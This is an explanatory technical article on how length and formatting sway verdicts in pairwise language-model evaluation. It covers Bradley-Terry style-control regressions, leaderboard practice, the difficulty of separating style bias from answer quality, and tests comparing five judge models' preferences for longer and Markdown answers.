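# How the effect of length and formatting on verdicts varies by judge, question and debate topic

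## Fitting one style coefficient for all verdicts

In pairwise comparison, a common way to evaluate language models, a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The judge may be a person (a human rater) or another language model (a judge model). In a debate, the judge reads two sides of an argument and decides which side won. Each choice is a verdict, and researchers collect thousands of verdicts to rank or train models.

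Verdicts depend on presentation as well as content. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people compare chat models that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Some of those wins may be deserved, since a longer answer can also be more complete. The usual remedy is a regression that estimates the average effect of differences in length or formatting on verdicts, then removes that effect from every comparison. This takes little computation and no extra data, and several public leaderboards rely on it. However, it assumes that the effect is the same for every judge, question and debate topic.

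### Log-odds, strengths and style terms

The regression works in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an outcome. A probability of 0.50 gives 0, 0.60 gives about 0.41, and 0.40 gives about −0.41. Log-odds can take any value, so the regression can add effects together. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the total back into a probability.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor a strength β and predicts verdicts from the difference:

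P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B)

A lead of 0.5 in strength means a 62% chance of winning. Only differences count, because adding the same constant to every β leaves all predictions unchanged. Leaderboards set the scale by convention, usually the one used in chess, where 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Style control adds one more term:

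P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here z holds the differences between the two texts in each style feature (length, headings, list items, bold text), and γ holds one style coefficient per feature. The regression estimates β and γ together. If a model wins partly because it writes long texts, and longer texts win more often regardless of which model wrote them, γ accounts for that advantage and the model's β falls. The corrected rating is the model's strength when z = 0, that is, when both texts have the same style.

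A model's constant habit of writing long answers is not enough to estimate γ, because each model has its own β. The estimate has to come from comparisons in which the length gap between two models is larger or smaller than usual. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) makes this point about its own estimates, which come from 116 models on Compar:IA, a French government comparison site.

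### The unit of the length gap

A style coefficient can't be interpreted without knowing the unit of the gap it multiplies, and the main users of the method have chosen different units. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post, set the pattern for leaderboards. LMSYS is the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It divides the difference between the two answers on a feature, such as length, by their sum, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B). It then standardises the result, so that one unit of z is one standard deviation across all comparisons. Dividing by the sum makes the gap relative, so twenty extra tokens (the word fragments in which language models count text) give a ratio of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

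*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the raw difference by its standard deviation and applies the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off at 1. A gap of one standard deviation then counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995, so once the gap is large, more text barely changes the prediction. Zilinskas and colleagues also standardise the raw difference but don't apply the curve. In the model that includes length, they only cap the most extreme 1% at each end.

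These choices make it risky to compare published coefficients directly. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, a coefficient of about 0.08. The LMSYS coefficient for length is 0.249, or about 28% higher odds. The two regressions use different units and control for different features, so these numbers don't show that French raters care a third as much about length.

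A style coefficient depends on which other features are in the fit. Long answers also tend to have more lists and more bold text, so the coefficients split the effect that these features share. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised the odds by 27% when it was the only style feature in the fit, by 19% when headings, lists, emoji and code blocks were added, and by 11% when length and language measures were included as well.

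### Style control on public leaderboards

LMSYS regressed Chatbot Arena votes on four style features and found that length had the largest effect. Its coefficient was 0.267 when length was the only feature, and adding the formatting counts lowered it only slightly, to 0.249. Adding length lowered the coefficient for lists much more, from 0.111 to 0.031. At 0.249, a one-standard-deviation gap in length is equivalent to about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, enough to give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match.

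That was enough to change the models' rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS called the analysis observational and warned that length and quality may be correlated.

In April 2025 the same project added an emoji count and five categories of tone to its measures of style, in Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A language model assigned the tone categories to each set of answers. Length kept nearly the same coefficient, 0.238. The tone coefficients were much smaller, ranging from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one. The coefficient for a very negative tone was close to zero (−0.003), yet answers with that tone beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute these wins to prompts such as "Roast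 me", where the user wants a harsh answer. If they are right, the near-zero coefficient is an average over prompts where a very negative tone helps and prompts where it hurts.

RSI Arena offers a rough check on how well such numbers apply to other voters. Huang and colleagues used the LMSYS formula and scaling but estimated γ from their own voters, separately for each of two rounds.

| Style feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 (95% interval) | Round 2 (95% interval) |
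|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, and most of the intervals are wide. For length, both intervals are compatible with the 2024 value, but for lists, both lie entirely above the 2024 value of 0.031. The standard deviation that defines the unit will differ somewhat between the two sites, but it is unlikely to differ by a factor of seven or more. Something about the voters, the questions or the models was different, and the regression can't show which. In the first round, voters rated NVIDIA's own chat model 21 points above the best model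 that an agent had trained, but the correction reduced the gap to one point.

Scale AI runs a leaderboard of the same type, using votes cast during ordinary conversations. Its chat application occasionally shows an answer from the model in use beside one from a rival and asks the user to choose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a formula with a single γ for all users and prompts, covering differences in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time. Two further terms account for any advantage a model gets from its screen position or from already being used in the conversation.

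Before any correction, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. These raw rates reflect both users' preference for longer answers and the strength of the models that write them, so Scale AI needs the regression to separate the two. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Slower answers also won more often. Scale AI suspects that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could be the cause.

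### What varies in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval replaces the human voters with a judge model. The benchmark has 805 fixed instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with that of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. Writing m for the evaluated model, b for the baseline and x for the instruction, their regression is

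P(m wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m,b · tanh(length gap) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

with the length gap in standard deviations. The θ terms are strengths, as in Bradley-Terry. The last term lets the chance of winning depend on the instruction, through a difficulty d_x that all models share and a sensitivity ψ that belongs to each model. To get the corrected win rate, they delete the length term and average the remaining probabilities over the instructions.

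This correction is only partly pooled. The length coefficient φ has its own value for each evaluated model, because Dubois and colleagues fit the models one at a time so that adding a new one doesn't change the old scores. (They estimate the instruction difficulties once, from all models together, and then reuse them.) However, φ does not vary by instruction. An instruction's difficulty can raise or lower a model's chances, but the reward for extra length is the same whether the instruction calls for one line or an essay. Each fit also uses only one judge model, so φ describes that judge's response to length, averaged over 805 instructions.

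Prompting the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arena did not introduce its own style control until later that year, so the corrected judge model was agreeing better with human voters whose votes also favoured length.

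A slope fitted to one model's verdicts can reflect something other than style, as Dubois and colleagues found when they tried to game their own metric. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers almost always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length, and removing the length term raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A weak penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%. The example is contrived, but this kind of error is generally more likely when a coefficient is fitted to less data.

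### Arena's current practice

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its default ranking has been style-controlled since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The method is still the one from 2024. Arena's *FAQ* describes a Bradley-Terry model with extra features for style, and Arena has released its leaderboard code as a package named Arena-Rank, which implements this extension. Arena also publishes the history of its text, vision, search and document boards both with and without style control.

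Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists the changes since then. In July 2025 Arena began to weight comparisons in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that models with few votes count fairly. In May 2026 it added two more terms to the regression for several boards, after it started turning some one-model chats into comparisons. One term accounts for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Each term gets a single coefficient, as each style feature does.

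The August 2025 entry bears most directly on a shared γ. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently when the models could search the web, and it switched the search board's default back to plain Bradley-Terry while it studied the difference. Arena, which runs the best-known style correction, gave no figures, but it had concluded that its chat coefficients did not suit a different kind of question.

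It is less clear whether Arena's leaderboards for prompt categories such as coding, mathematics or creative writing use separate style coefficients. Arena has estimated coefficients by category, and LMArena (2025) published a chart of them alongside a release of 140,000 conversations. Arena may well produce each category board by running the ordinary regression on that category's votes alone, which would give each category its own γ. But it doesn't specify in the changelog, the FAQ or the announcement of its code whether it does this or reuses the γ fitted to all votes.

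LMArena also found that the overall style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time, even though the share of coding and hard prompts had grown. This is only mild evidence against very large differences between categories, because changes in opposite directions would cancel in the average.

### What a pooled coefficient averages over

A pooled γ is an average over the voters, questions and model pairs in the data, and their mix determines the weights. In SEAL Showdown, coding makes up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%, so the length coefficient mostly reflects casual questions. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, which leaves almost no data for estimating a coefficient for each of them. Pooling is therefore partly a necessity for human raters on open websites.

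An average length coefficient can hide differences between judges. Suppose three judges have coefficients of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, so the first strongly favours longer texts, the second slightly favours them, and the third favours shorter ones. Each gives the same number of verdicts on pairs of texts that are equal in quality (β_A = β_B) and differ in length by exactly one standard deviation. The probability that a judge picks the longer text is then σ of that judge's coefficient.

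| Judge's own coefficient | Chance of picking the longer text | Pooled prediction | Error of the pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.18 too low |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 too low |
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.19 too high |

Logistic regression chooses γ so that Σ z(y − p) = 0, where y is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and p is the predicted probability. When every gap has the same size, the predicted share of wins for the longer text must equal the observed share. Here that share is the average of 0.77, 0.60 and 0.40, or 0.59, and the coefficient that yields it is ln(0.59/0.41), about 0.36. This coefficient fits the middle judge well, but it misses most of the preference of the judge at 1.2 and has the wrong sign for the judge at −0.4.

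The pooled coefficient is also lower than 0.4, the mean of the three coefficients. The regression in effect averages probabilities, and the logistic curve flattens as it moves away from one half. Raising the coefficient from 0.4 to 1.2 adds 0.17 to the probability of choosing the longer text, while lowering it by the same amount, to −0.4, subtracts 0.20. The two outer judges therefore do not cancel out, and the average probability is below σ(0.4) = 0.60. The shortfall is approximately half the variance of the coefficients times the curvature of σ at their mean, or 0.01 here. The more the judges differ, the further the pooled coefficient falls below the typical judge's. A regression with random slopes, which lets the coefficient vary from judge to judge around a common centre, would estimate the 0.4 instead.

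The pooled value also depends on the length gaps between the paired texts. If the same three judges saw only pairs half a standard deviation apart, the fit would give 0.39. At two standard deviations it would give 0.29, because the judge at 1.2 would already pick the longer text 92% of the time and couldn't raise the average much further. The share of verdicts from each judge matters even more. If the judge at 1.2 supplied 60% of the verdicts and the other two 20% each, the pooled coefficient at a gap of one standard deviation would rise from 0.36 to 0.67, even with each judge's own coefficient unchanged.

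Three identical judges, each with a coefficient of 0.36, would also pick the longer text 59% of the time at that gap. An analyst can distinguish them from the three judges in the table only by knowing which judge gave each verdict.

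## Checking that the coefficient measures bias and not quality

An analyst who knows which judge gave each verdict, or what type of question it concerned, can fit a separate length coefficient for each judge or question type. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5 for mathematics questions and 0.1 for casual chat. Judges may be more biased towards long answers on mathematics questions, or long answers to those questions may be better because they show the working, while a long reply in casual chat adds little. Mathematics needs a larger correction if the difference comes from bias, but that correction penalises the better answers if the difference comes from quality.

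Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control for LMSYS. Their *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. The same difficulty arises in the French votes. The change in a model's rating under style control correlates at −0.98 with how heavily the model formats its answers, so the correction works as designed, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the correction removed bias or quality.

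### Why verdicts alone may not be enough

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that in one common setting no number of verdicts can separate the two. In their model each text i has its own quality θ_i and one fixed style value x_i, for example 0 if it is terse and 1 if it is elaborate. When a judge sees text a first and text b second,

P(the judge picks a) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ)

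where c is the style coefficient and κ is a preference for whichever text comes first. Now choose any number δ, add δx_i to the quality of every text and subtract δ from c. The expression inside σ becomes

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ = θ_a − θ_b + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ

The terms in δ cancel, so every probability stays the same. Suppose an elaborate text beats a terse one 73% of the time (log-odds of 1.0) once the order effect is removed. The elaborate text may lead by 0.2 in quality and gain 0.8 from the judge's bias, lead by 0.8 and gain 0.2, or lead by 1.3 and lose 0.3 because the judge dislikes elaboration. Verdicts determine only the sum θ_i + c·x_i, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, and the order effect κ. They can determine κ because the same two texts can appear in either order.

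Xu and colleagues confirmed the algebra on real judge models. They fixed c at a series of values, refitted all the other parameters each time and recorded the best log-likelihood, which measures how well the parameter values fit the verdicts. Log-likelihood is measured in nats, and a difference of 3 nats means that one set of values makes the verdicts about 20 times as probable as another. They tested four judge models on a total of 48 pools, which ranged from 16 texts (240 comparisons) to 80 texts (6,320 comparisons). In all 48, moving c across a range of two units changed the best log-likelihood by 0.0000 nats. If an analyst moves c without refitting the qualities, the fit gets much worse, which wrongly suggests that the verdicts favour a particular value of c.

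Software can still return an estimate of c, because most fitting procedures add a penalty, or in Bayesian terms a prior, that pulls parameters towards zero. The penalty then decides how to divide apparent quality between quality and bias. Xu and colleagues derive the result for one style feature:

ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here φ is apparent quality, N is the number of texts, λ is the strength of the pull on the qualities and 1/τ² is the strength of the pull on c. When the pull on c is weak, this is nearly Cov(φ, x)/Var(x), the slope of apparent quality on style. The fit therefore treats any part of apparent quality that rises with the style feature as bias, which in effect assumes that real quality is unrelated to style. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) makes the same assumption in an earlier ranking model, where an item's intrinsic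 score is defined as the part of its score orthogonal to its measured features.

Learning the strength of the penalty from the data, as hierarchical models do, doesn't help separate bias from quality. Xu and colleagues note that this only selects among assumptions about quality and style. Random slopes have the same limit, since they share information between groups but add none about the split between quality and style within a group.

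The problem is less serious when several judges compare the same texts. If the judges share one set of qualities, adding δx_i to those qualities requires subtracting the same δ from every judge's coefficient, so the differences between judges stay fixed. For example, if one judge picks the elaborate text 73% of the time and another 60%, their coefficients differ by about 0.6, whatever the texts' real quality. This holds only if both judges respond equally strongly to quality. When the elaborate texts are also the better ones, a judge that responds less to quality will appear less biased towards elaboration. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the coefficients they report for fifteen judge models only relative to one another. Comparing question types is harder because mathematics answers and chat replies are different texts. δ can take a different value for each type, so neither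 the two coefficients nor the difference between them can be recovered.

### Showing the same content in two styles

Xu and colleagues separate bias from quality with paired renderings, which present the same content in two styles. Each text listed six statements, some true and some false, and they defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The terse version contained only the statements, while the elaborate version added an authoritative-sounding clause to each one without adding any facts. Both versions have the same quality, so the quality term cancels when a judge compares them, and the log-odds reduce to c·(x_elaborate − x_terse) + κ. Presenting the pair in both orders isolates κ and leaves c.

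The table gives the change in log-likelihood over a range of two units in c, for two analyses of the same verdicts.

| Number of contents, each in two styles | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality term for each version | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| One quality term shared by both versions | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

Even with a difference of 10.8 nats, the best value of c in the range makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst. The gain comes entirely from knowing that both versions have the same content. Penalties can still distort the estimate, but the analyst can control how much. With 40 contents, a weak penalty on the qualities moved c by 0.09 on average from its unpenalised value, and a penalty 25 times as strong moved it by 0.66.

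For ordinary answers, equal content is harder to guarantee. Someone has to rewrite the answer, usually with a language model, and the rewrite may change more than its style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RATE* for reward models, which score one text at a time and whose scores are used to train chat models. They found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when told to change only one other feature. They therefore rewrite each answer twice. To measure the effect of length on a long answer, they shorten it, lengthen the shortened version, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites have lost the typing errors, so the errors don't affect the comparison.

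Researchers tested this by adding typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, because starting with a vowel should itself have almost no effect on the score. A plain comparison of averages and a single rewrite both showed an effect that grew as the researchers added errors, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave a much larger effect of length than the double rewrite did. Much of the apparent length bias in those models therefore came from other differences between long and short answers.

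However, the double rewrite depends on the unintended changes being the same in both directions. This is plausible for typing errors but less so for length, since a model tends to add details when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had this problem with human raters. In its original comparisons, the longer text was also the better one 99.3% of the time, and raters preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers then had raters judge the same pairs again, using new versions written to reverse the difference in length. They concluded that this still couldn't separate length bias from substance, because writing to a word count may change the quality.

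Testing a judge with both padded and shortened answers can help separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions padded with filler, and also with versions cut short. A judge that responds only to length will pick the longer text in both tests, while one that responds only to quality will pick it only when the shorter text is incomplete. Three of the five judge models favoured the padded answers (scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference) and also picked the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of pairs, so they respond to both length and quality. Claude slightly disfavoured padding (−0.12) and picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

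The kind of extra text matters too. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version in every pair with equal content, but marked answers down for obvious filler. A coefficient for word count would combine these opposite effects.

### Leaderboards with many texts per competitor

The exact proof does not apply to Arena's data because the strength β belongs to a chat model, not to a single answer, so the length gap between two models varies between comparisons. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, gives the general condition for estimating the coefficient, which is that the style gap cannot be predicted exactly from which competitors met. With several style features, the unpredicted parts must also not duplicate one another. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*,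 call features that vary between comparisons dynamic covariates, and give home advantage in sport as an example.

Being able to estimate the coefficient doesn't make it a measure of bias. A model's answers also vary in quality, and the regression gives the model only one strength. Suppose the true log-odds are

β_A − β_B + γ·z + u

where z is the length gap and u is the difference in how far each answer departs from its model's usual quality. If longer answers are typically better than the same model's shorter ones, u contains a part ρ·z that rises with the length gap. The regression then returns roughly γ + ρ. Verdicts can't divide this sum, for the same reason that they couldn't divide apparent quality earlier. The LMSYS length coefficient of 0.249 could be all bias, or it could be about 0.10 of bias and 0.15 of quality. In the second case, the correction takes away two and a half times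 as much as the bias warrants. The error can also go the other way, because a model that rambles when it doesn't know the answer makes ρ negative, and the regression then understates the bias.

Because ρ can differ between question types, a difference in fitted coefficients is weak evidence that judges apply different standards. The coefficients also don't show why style had a different effect on Arena's search board. Voters may respond differently to the style of search answers, or longer search answers may contain more of what the user asked for.

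In one grading experiment, the relation between length and score depended on which answers were compared. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using the official answers and scoring criteria where the examiners had published them. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of +0.60 to +0.74 depending on the judge. Yet the two models' average scores were almost equal, 0.868 of full marks for Luna and 0.875 for Sonnet, although Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long (about 520 characters against 230). Luna's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort rose, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

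Lin's explanation is that, within a question, answers that meet more of the criteria are both longer and better, but a model's habit of writing at length does not raise its scores. If so, a correction based on the pattern within questions would penalise Sonnet for an advantage that its length never gave it. A leaderboard can have the same error, because it estimates the length coefficient from how answers vary around each model's usual length, then uses that coefficient to adjust for differences in usual length between models.

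The evidence for this explanation is limited because the comparison of long and short writers involves only two models. Their scores could be equal because the answers were equally good and the judges ignored length, or because Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and a bonus for length made up the difference. The experiment can't rule out the second possibility, since no human examiner marked the answers. But it is less likely here than in an open-ended comparison, because the judges mostly had an official answer to check against and awarded points for specific criteria.

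### When correction helps and when it harms

How a correction affects the final ranking depends on how closely style tracks quality. Suppose elaborate texts are truly 0.6 better and the judge's bias adds another 0.4. Without a correction, they score 0.4 too high. A correction based on the assumption that quality and style are unrelated, with c only weakly constrained, removes the whole 1.0, so they score 0.6 too low.

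Xu and colleagues measured this in a simulation, with a judge whose true style coefficient was 1. The benefit of correction fell steadily as the correlation between quality and style increased, and above about 0.45 correction made the ranking worse. In further simulations this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of texts. It was 0.22 for a judge with a coefficient of 0.5 and 0.60 for one with a coefficient of 3. At a correlation of 0.4, the same correction would therefore improve the ranking from the strongly biased judge and damage the ranking from the mildly biased one. When the simulated judge had no bias, the share of the truly best texts that the ranking recovered fell from 0.86 to 0.79 after correction.

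The same contrast appears in real benchmarks. LLMBar has pairs of answers in which humans labeled the better one, and in its adversarial subsets the worse answer is designed to look attractive. SummEval has machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Nectar has seven answers per prompt, ranked by GPT-4. The LLMBar figures below are the share of pairs on which the result agrees with the human label. The SummEval and Nectar figures are the share of the best texts that were recovered.

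| Benchmark | Relation between length and quality | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor (adversarial) | The longer answer is better in 13% of pairs | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual (adversarial) | The worse answer is superficially attractive | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural | The longer answer is better in 56% of pairs | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Longer summaries receive higher human scores | 0.52 | 0.43 |
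| Nectar | Longer answers receive higher GPT-4 rankings | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On the Neighbor pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, about three times the rate in the human labels. A coefficient fitted only to how often the judge picks the longer answer would miss this bias, because 40% looks like a mild preference for shorter answers. On the Natural pairs, the judge preferred the longer answer 55% of the time, compared with 56% in the human labels, so there was no length bias to correct.

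The results in the table are not fully comparable across benchmarks because Xu and colleagues used different corrections. For LLMBar, they learned the correction from human labels and tested it on held-out pairs. For SummEval and Nectar, they used an unsupervised correction, which assumes that quality and style are unrelated. A correction trained on SummEval's human scores could have learned that length was informative there and kept its effect. The LLMBar result therefore shows that correction works when trusted labels show how length relates to quality. Xu and colleagues later use a small set of such labels to decide when to apply the unsupervised correction.

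Another weakness of Nectar as a test is that its ranking comes from a judge model that rewards detail, so some of the measured harm may come from removing a preference that the ranking shares. SummEval is better evidence that correction can remove real quality because people assigned its scores, although the result covers only 20 articles.

### Desirability and information mass

Some of the disagreement is about what a length correction should remove. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality that a judge perceives in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the chance that the judge will find the answer acceptable, given traits such as consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional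 entropy (roughly, how much of the answer can't be predicted from the question), and it generally rises with length. Hu and colleagues treat perceived quality as proportional to the sum of the two, and derive win rates from which answer has the higher total.

They tested desirability and information mass separately on AlpacaEval by instructing GPT-4 to write in different ways and comparing the results with its ordinary answers. Biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the same information mass won much less than half the time. Answers pasted three times, which were longer but contained no more information, also won less than half the time. When the instructions didn't affect desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. On this account, judges reward length mainly because longer answers contain more information. Length coefficients could then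 differ between question types simply because extra information matters more for some questions than for others.

These experiments show that information mass and desirability both matter, but not that their effects simply add up. The account is also hard to refute because desirability isn't measured independently here. A longer answer's win can be attributed to information mass, and its loss to lower desirability. Entropy doesn't distinguish useful facts from varied but empty wording. The elaborate clauses that GPT-4o-mini favored contained no facts, yet they would probably raise an entropy score.

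Hu and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate with human raters' choices. They then repeated the human comparison using baseline answers from the same 200-word length band.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human raters, usual baseline | Judge model, uncorrected | Judge model, length-controlled | Human raters, length-matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
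| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The last column is the fairer test of the length-controlled rate, because Dubois and colleagues designed that rate to estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, and the rate does miss the human rate in the first column by as much as 24 points, but its errors against the last column are only 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The largest of these is for the instruction that asked for relevance and logic as well as detail. Human raters still preferred those answers at similar lengths, but the correction put them slightly below an even chance of winning, which suggests that it removed some real quality along with the length effect. Matching lengths is also imperfect because, as Hu and colleagues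 acknowledge, cutting or expanding a baseline answer to fit a length band can change its quality.

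## Testing whether judge models differ

A judge's verdict on ordinary answers reflects both its response to style and its assessment of quality. If two judge models read the same pairs of texts, and the texts in each pair have the same content, differences in quality can't explain why the judges choose differently. Finding out whether judges differ is therefore easier than measuring how biased any one of them is.

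### A test with controlled pairs

The test needs two versions of each answer, for example a concise one and a padded one, with equal content. Human readers should check that the content is equal. *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a 2026 study of bias in judge models, describes such a check. Six graduate students compared 250 lengthened answers with the originals, with three ratings per pair on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The check was meant to ensure that lengthening had not damaged the answers, so the results include the share of ratings of 1 or 2. For a test of length preference, the share of 4s and 5s matters at least as much, because if padding improves an answer, a judge that responds only to quality will seem to favour length.

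Each judge then sees every pair twice, once in each order. A verdict scores +1 if the judge picks the padded version, −1 if it picks the concise version and 0 for a tie. The average is the judge's net preference:

b = P(picks padded) − P(picks concise)

A judge that always picks the first answer scores +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so its net preference is 0. If there are no ties, a net preference of 0.44 means the judge picks the padded version 72% of the time. The judge's style coefficient for this amount of padding is the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94.

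The two verdicts on a pair are not independent, so the analyst should average them and treat the pair as the unit. With n pairs, the standard error of b is at most √((1 − b²)/n). To compare two judges, the analyst subtracts one judge's score from the other's on each pair and averages the differences. A bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the pairs at random and recalculates the average, gives a confidence interval for that average. Using the same pairs for both judges helps because an accidental difference in quality within a pair affects both scores and largely cancels in the subtraction.

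With a small set of pairs, the test can detect only large differences. With 50 pairs, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in net preference of about 0.56, and the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 requires about 400 pairs. Both figures assume independent verdicts, and fewer pairs are needed if the judges tend to choose the same version on the same pairs. Five judges also give ten comparisons, and the largest of ten differences will look large even if all the judges are alike. A single test of heterogeneity, such as Cochran's Q, avoids this problem by comparing the spread of all the estimates with their sampling error.

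### Length and Markdown preferences of five judges

Sadman Kabir Soumik tested five judge models in this way for *Judging the Judges*. The 50 questions covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and instruction following. For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded them to an average of 178 words without adding facts. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. The test with shortened answers, covered in the previous section, used 25 other pairs, in which complete answers of about 485 words were cut to about 182. For the formatting test, the judges compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in both orders.

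Soumik prints no intervals for the resulting scores. Those below are the widest that 50 pairs allow, and any ties would make them narrower.

| Judge model | Net preference for the longer answer (95% interval) | Net preference for Markdown (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 (0.19 to 0.69) | +0.40 (0.15 to 0.65) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 (0.15 to 0.65) | +0.76 (0.58 to 0.94) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 (−0.03 to 0.51) | +0.72 (0.53 to 0.91) |
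| GPT-4o | −0.04 (−0.32 to 0.24) | +0.10 (−0.18 to 0.38) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 (−0.40 to 0.16) | +0.68 (0.48 to 0.88) |

One summary sentence in the paper contradicts these figures by reporting a negative length score for all five judges. It appears to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length.

The judges differ by more than chance would explain (Cochran's Q, p ≈ 0.007 for length and p < 0.001 for Markdown). Their ranking also changes between the two features. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest score for length but strongly prefers Markdown, while Llama has the highest score for length and only the fourth highest for Markdown. Each judge therefore needs a separate coefficient for each feature, because a single number for response to style would misdescribe both Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama.

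The judges saw each length pair in only one order, a weakness the Markdown result does not share. The longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16. Soumik found almost no preference for either position, but measured it on identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. On ordinary answers, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first answer at a rate 12.5 percentage points away from 50%. A preference of that size could move Flash's length score by about 0.09 in either direction. This is too little to explain the gap between Llama and Claude, but it adds to the doubt about whether Flash favours length at all.

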